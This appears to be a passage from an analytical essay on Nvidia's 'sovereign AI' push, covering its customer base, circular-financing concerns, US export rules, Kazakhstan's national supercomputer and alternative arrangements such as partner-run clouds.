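Fortune reported that in the quarter to July 2026 hyperscalers accounted for $48.7 billion of Nvidia's data center revenue and ACIE for $40.3 billion. More than half of that revenue thus came from a few very large customers that also compete with Nvidia. Amazon and Google, for instance, design their own AI chips. Meinhardt and colleagues interpret Nvidia's partnerships with governments and telecoms companies as part of a strategy to broaden its customer base before the hyperscalers cut back.

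Kress described the market beyond the hyperscalers as customers "with no interest in designing their own custom silicon", and Huang said they need an entire factory rather than individual chips. These buyers are valuable to Nvidia because they have fewer alternatives and buy the networking and software along with the GPUs. Revenue from this group, ACIE, also grew faster, rising 25% in the quarter against 13% for hyperscale.

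One objection to this account is that Nvidia had no trouble selling its chips in 2026. Kress expected revenue to grow by about 70% in the next fiscal year, and said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling but supply was too short to meet them. The hyperscalers had not cut back either. Amazon's cloud division had just agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over about two years. American companies would have taken the chips that went to Armenia, so it's hard to argue that Nvidia courted governments to get rid of unsold stock.

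The motive makes more sense over a longer period, because shortages end and a supplier with hundreds of buyers is then in a stronger position than one with five, especially if engineers in every country have trained on its software. Kress also pointed out that a country can allocate land and power to a local cloud partner in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler. If electricity limits how many chips the world can run, sovereign AI gives Nvidia access to electricity that its biggest customers would struggle to get.

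### Nvidia's investments in its own customers

Nvidia also invests in companies that use its chips. Basu put its investments in Europe at roughly $10 billion in October 2026. Huang's tour that month included stakes in four French start-ups and five British ones. Nvidia also owns shares in one of its customers, Mistral, whose data center is the French entry in the table above.

The European sum is small compared with Nvidia's support for the leading AI developers. Kress said in August that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in them. It had also arranged for six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to set up platforms that would raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for the developers' data centers. Nvidia expected about a quarter of its business in the following year to come from AI developers it was supporting with its own balance sheet.

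Investors worry that some of this demand isn't real. If Nvidia gives a company money and the company spends it on GPUs, Nvidia's revenue goes up, but no new money comes in from outside. The growth lasts only as long as Nvidia and other investors keep paying. Basu reported that shares and bonds of CoreWeave, a neocloud that Nvidia has backed, and of similar companies had plunged because investors feared they would struggle to repay the billions they had borrowed for Nvidia's chips. Sovereign AI also depends on neoclouds, though not always the same ones.

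Kress raised the charge of "circular financing" before any analyst did, and answered, "We see it differently." She said the developers have real customers whose use is growing fast, and that Nvidia expects a good return on the shares. She also said Nvidia's risk is limited because the GPUs suit any kind of AI model, so another customer can take over the machines if one fails.

The first part is the strongest, since people outside the circle do pay for AI, and Nvidia said that customers were fully using its GPUs in every cloud. The third is weaker than it sounds. Another customer can take over the machines if one company fails, but not if demand falls everywhere at once, which is what people who fear a bubble have in mind. The machines also lose value quickly. Kress said on the same call that Vera Rubin does 30 times as much work per megawatt as the last version of Blackwell, the chip in Yotta's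 cluster.

Lenders to a national data center project find it reassuring that an American AI company could rent the GPUs if local hospitals and universities don't. But for a government that gave up land and electricity so that its own people could build AI, that outcome would mean the project had failed.

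## What buyers control, and the charge that this is a chip-sales pitch

Critics of Nvidia's version of sovereign AI often make three complaints together: that the buyer stays dependent on the United States, that Nvidia promoted the idea to sell chips, and that the word "sovereign" gives governments an excuse to control their own citizens. All three could be true, but they don't support one another. A buyer that depends on the United States may still have made a good purchase, and Nvidia could be right about sovereign AI even if it promoted the idea to sell chips. Ending the dependence could also make state control worse, because a government that controlled every part of its AI would have more power to misuse it.

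### What the owner of an AI factory controls

Suppose a national telecoms company buys a complete AI factory from Nvidia and runs it at home.

| Layer | What the country can decide | What it can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Land, power and building | Where the machines stand, how much electricity they get, who may enter | Little, unless it imports its energy |
| Chips | How to use the ones it has installed | Their design, their manufacture in Taiwan, the supply of replacements, any US license |
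| Nvidia's software | Which programs to run on it | Updates, prices, how easily the code would move to a rival's chips |
| Access and data | Who gets computing time, where data stays, which law applies | How much capacity certain foreign customers may rent, where US rules apply |
| Models | Which open-weight model to adapt, or whether to train its own | How foreign developers train theirs, whether closed models stay available |
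| Applications | Almost everything | Whether a foreign model behind a service keeps running |

The clearest gain for buyers is legal. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Snow recounts in *The myth of AI independence* that French legislators asked Microsoft to guarantee that it wouldn't send French citizens' data to the United States without French approval, and that Microsoft couldn't promise this. A telecoms company with no American parent is in a better position, since Nvidia sells it the machines but doesn't hold its customers' data. This gain is weaker where the data center's owner is American, as Crusoe is in Israel.

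The dependence is greatest in chips and software. Snow puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at roughly 90% and notes that its only serious rival, AMD, is also American. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that a buyer who wanted to switch to AMD or Intel would have to rewrite a lot of code. The more a country's engineers build on Nvidia's system, the more code they would have to rewrite.

An article in Fortune (2025) argued that a country has only "a repackaged dependency" if it owns a model's trained parameters but relies on imported tools and outsourced labor. That is fair, but it leaves out how soon losing a supplier would cause harm. A customer who rents a foreign service can lose it in a day, while the owner of a data center has perhaps a few years to find another supplier, since its installed chips keep working.

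### What Stanford's survey found

Meinhardt and colleagues, at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), looked at the main sovereignty offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI, along with a looser selection of smaller companies. They relied mostly on the sellers' own announcements and filled gaps with press reports. They counted an Nvidia project only if Nvidia or an official partner called it an "AI factory", so their map partly reflects marketing language.

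They concluded that these offers "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the sellers, and that packages covering many layers, such as Nvidia's, can deepen it. The smaller companies all relied on something foreign too, whether Nvidia's chips, Taiwanese manufacturing, a Microsoft partnership or another country's language model. These companies mostly used "sovereign" to describe where a system runs and under whose law, not where its parts come from.

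The survey also found that most of the offers give customers workable ways to keep public records and citizens' data in the country, and that many give local developers access to GPUs for the first time.

This is good evidence about what companies sell, but weaker about what happens to the buyers, because Meinhardt and colleagues didn't examine contracts or measure how dependent a country was before and after a purchase. HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, and one of the brief's four authors consults for Google. The main finding is unwelcome to all of these companies, so the funding is little reason to doubt it.

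### Kazakhstan's supercomputer

Kazakhstan hired Presight, a company from the United Arab Emirates, to help build a national supercomputer, which was due in 2024. In March 2025 it still wasn't finished, because US export restrictions had delayed the Nvidia chips, according to The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan’s Bid For AI Sovereignty* (2025).

A US quota introduced in January 2025 let Kazakhstan import the chips without a special license, the digital minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, says in The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan’s New Supercomputer Marks Breakthrough in National Tech Independence*. The quota was almost certainly part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Madiyev's ministry hurried to upgrade its data center and take delivery before stricter rules were due in May. The Astana Times' *Supercomputer With NVIDIA Chips Arrives in Kazakhstan*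 reported that the ministry announced the machine's arrival on 19 May. That same month, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev launched the supercomputer on 9 July 2025. It uses Nvidia's H200 chips and later ranked 86th in the world, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*. Start-ups, universities and government agencies, many of which had previously rented from Amazon or Google, can use it for free. Kazakhstan therefore got much of what it wanted, including a say over who uses the machine, but it could not control the timing, which depended on two American decisions. After the launch, Madiyev said that Kazakh specialists would take over full operational control only gradually.

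The country's language models came before the machine. Researchers at Nazarbayev University unveiled KazLLM in December 2024, and two months later a team in Abu Dhabi followed with Sherkala, built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The Diplomat suggests that text was scarcer than computing power. About three of every 10,000 pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, are in Kazakh.

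### The export rules since November 2026

The US Commerce Department changed its rules again on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main points:

- Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to countries in three groups on the US control list (D:1, D:4 and D:5). Kazakhstan has long been in D:1. D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia.
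- They now also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying buyers that have their headquarters in the United States.
- Anywhere in the world, they need a license if they know that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau.
- The department formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

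The exemption for American buyers is awkward for Nvidia's pitch. Singapore was one of the five examples in Lee's 2024 post, and Nvidia's July 2026 text featured Brazil. Singtel now needs a US license for its next advanced chips, while an American cloud company building there may not. In those five countries, the rule favors the foreign-owned data centers that sovereign AI was supposed to make less necessary.

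The rule on foreign customers also affects a decision that seems to belong to the owner. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge, says the rule is meant to stop companies that can't import this computing power from renting it in third countries.

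Kazakhstan may soon have to deal with this. During a visit by Huang in October 2026, the Kazakh group Freedom Holding announced a $2 billion "Sovereign AI Hub" and an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a month later Tokayev told President Vladimir Putin that the Russian companies Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in Kazakhstan. Russia had just allowed its companies to use data centers abroad, with permission from its security services. Neither company has said whether it will. But if Yandex wanted a large share of a new Kazakh cluster, the supplier would need American permission, even with Tokayev's approval.

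The Government of Kazakhstan says it also plans a $10 billion cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which it expects to earn at least $3 billion a year in exports. The project's size and much of its foreign customer base would depend on US licenses. AiSeek's *Firebird.ai Secures Nvidia Licence for 45,000 GPUs in Kazakhstan* (2026) reports that a license has already been granted for a separate data center, but it is a machine-written news summary and so a weak source.

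### Does the dependence matter?

Defenders of sovereign AI can reply that nobody controls every layer. The Brookings Institution report *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls full control structurally infeasible for almost any country. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) describes self-sufficiency as a "strategic dead end" for middle powers and notes that even the ultrapure silicon for chips comes from a handful of producers. The United States designs the leading chips but relies on Taiwan to make them. China comes closest to an exception, with AI chips from Huawei and Baidu, though Snow doubts that these are a real alternative to American ones yet.

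CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, prefers the term "partial sovereignty". India, for example, has its own language models and public datasets but imports its GPUs and uses American clouds. On this view, a country should ask which dependencies it can accept, and a domestic AI factory may be a sensible way to remove some dependencies.

This argument defends the purchase well but the slogan poorly. If no country can own every layer, a seller should explain which layers the customer will own, and Lee refers to a nation's "own" infrastructure without explaining that.

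Open-weight models give the defenders a better argument. The US order that took Anthropic's top models offline in June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it had to disable them for everyone. According to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, a blog post from that month, the order reportedly applied even to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models. A government running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept access to that model, even if every machine came from Nvidia.

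Nvidia has an interest in this too, because people who run free models need GPUs. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, reported that the company released another open-weight model, Nemotron 4 Super, in December 2026 with the line "own your own intelligence".

### Nvidia's interest in the idea

Few people dispute that Nvidia gains from sovereign AI. In the July 2024 essay that opened with Lee's post, the DFRLab described sovereign AI as an attempt to turn growing demand from governments into a new market. ABI Research, a technology consultancy, called Huang's campaign a "market-making tour" with "significant upside" for Nvidia, but the same sentence adds that sovereign AI "does still have validity". ABI reasoned that every country with serious AI plans needs more computing power, and that building some of it locally helps keep control over data.

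ABI was right not to treat Nvidia's interest in selling chips as a refutation of its argument. Whether a government needs its own computing power depends on that government's circumstances. Commercial interests don't refute Nvidia's opponents either. Tanner and colleagues at Brookings argue against trying to own everything, and Brookings' donors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would rather rent computing power to governments than see them buy their own.

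A government can mostly trust Nvidia that its machines run. But Nvidia's interest in selling them is still a reason to get independent advice on the size of the order, the cost of replacing it and whether renting would do. Nvidia's texts cover these matters least.

Much of the demand predates Nvidia's pitch. China claimed sovereignty over its part of the internet in 2010 and published a national AI plan in 2017. The United Arab Emirates had an Arabic language model, JAIS, in 2023. Tanner and colleagues say in the full Brookings report that US export controls pushed governments to build their own capabilities by showing them that they could be cut off. By restricting exports of Nvidia's own products, the US government thus helped create the fear that Nvidia's pitch appeals to.

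Nvidia mainly added a particular answer to older worries, the domestic AI factory, and a name that made those worries sound like a list of things to buy. The charge that it invented the demand is therefore weak, but there is a much stronger case that it steered the demand toward large hardware purchases.

### The three traps

The DFRLab's essay focuses less on Nvidia's profits than on the governments that already use the language of sovereignty. China and Russia have long used it to argue that states alone should govern the internet, without the engineers and civil society groups that have helped run it. In 2011 they and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations along those lines. The essay warns that "sovereign AI" could make this position more respectable, and it describes three traps. Its main subject is data, so it addresses chips only indirectly.

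Countries building sovereign AI have so far mostly kept collaborating on the technology, despite predictions that closed borders and limits on the flow of data would lead them to share less knowledge. Emirati researchers adapted an American model to Kazakh culture to make Sherkala. The Canadian company Cohere agreed to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha in the name of sovereign AI, and Singapore built its SEA-LION models for all of Southeast Asia. The same critics predicted that countries would find it harder to agree on common rules, and international rules have indeed done worse. But the most striking retreat, President Trump's order in early 2026 for the US government to leave or stop funding 66 international organizations, was not a result of small countries buying GPUs.

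**Governments become the sole guarantors of rights.** The essay warns that states may nationalize data, increase surveillance to collect it, and build datasets around an official national identity that excludes minorities. The danger is clear in Kazakhstan, where the supercomputer sits in a ministry's data center and Reporters Without Borders ranked the country 142nd out of 180 for press freedom in 2024. But The Diplomat expects tight control of information to hold Kazakh AI back, because it limits the text available to the models. There is no sign yet that the supercomputer has made censorship worse.

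**Governments can use sovereign AI for political control.** A state could train its model to treat opponents as threats or to repeat the official story. China, which was already censoring its models when the essay appeared, remains the clearest case. Taiwan, by contrast, developed its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese models that must follow "core socialist" values.

On this evidence, the essay overestimated the influence of a word. Its underlying worry holds up better, and it applies to the machines whatever Nvidia calls them. A local operator that answers to a national regulator is hard for Washington to pressure, but it is also poorly placed to refuse its own government. An American cloud company might decline to hand over a dissident's messages or might leave the country, while a state-owned telecoms company can do neither. In a democracy with independent courts, protection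 from foreign orders is probably worth this risk. Elsewhere, people may be worse off because their data stays in the country.

### What critics would do instead

Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government lists its dependencies layer by layer, decides which ones it can realistically reduce, spreads its purchases among suppliers and partners, and writes technical standards into its contracts so that it can switch. A country that followed this method might still buy an AI factory from Nvidia, but it would probably buy a smaller one and insist on code that also runs on other chips. Spreading purchases has limits, because a country that adds AMD is less dependent on Nvidia but no less dependent on Washington, and one that adds Huawei becomes dependent on Beijing. Chinese companies make a similar pitch to Nvidia's. CSET notes that Zhipu markets "sovereign"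 language-model systems to foreign governments.

The American hyperscalers offer sovereign clouds, which Meinhardt and colleagues sort by who runs them. The table sets these beside the other choices.

| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Exposure to US data requests | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's cloud with added controls | The American company | Remains, though customers can sometimes hold the encryption keys | An American order to suspend the service |
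| Partner-run cloud, such as S3NS or Bleu in France | A local company, with Google's or Microsoft's technology | Much lower | An end to updates |
| Disconnected cloud | Security-cleared local staff | Very low | Hidden links to the supplier |
| Domestic AI factory from Nvidia | A local telecoms or cloud company | Low if the owner isn't American | Late or refused replacement chips |
| Shared regional center | Several countries together | Low if the operator isn't American | Disputes over access, and the same chip supply |

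Snow argues, without giving prices, that because hyperscalers buy in bulk, they could provide the same computing capacity for less than governments pay to build it. Meinhardt and colleagues write that sovereign clouds cost more and are more complicated to run than ordinary ones. For a ministry that mainly wants to protect its records, a partner-run cloud looks like the better bargain. But it doesn't give a country's researchers their own machine, which is what Kazakhstan wanted.

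Shared capacity suits countries too small to keep a large data center busy. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, argues that countries don't need the whole stack, only enough pooled computing power to make their rules credible and their dependence reversible. Reversibility is a more useful test than ownership because a government can check it, for example by asking whether its hospitals could move to another supplier within a year and whether anyone has tried.

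None of these arrangements removes the need for American chips, so *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* proposes that Washington give partners firmer assurances that they will keep access if US policy changes. It concedes that the United States would never bind itself to supply a country that became an adversary. A regional group would still have more bargaining power than a country buying alone. The European Union, with its planned gigafactories, is a far bigger customer than Kazakhstan, which was waiting for a single machine in 2024.
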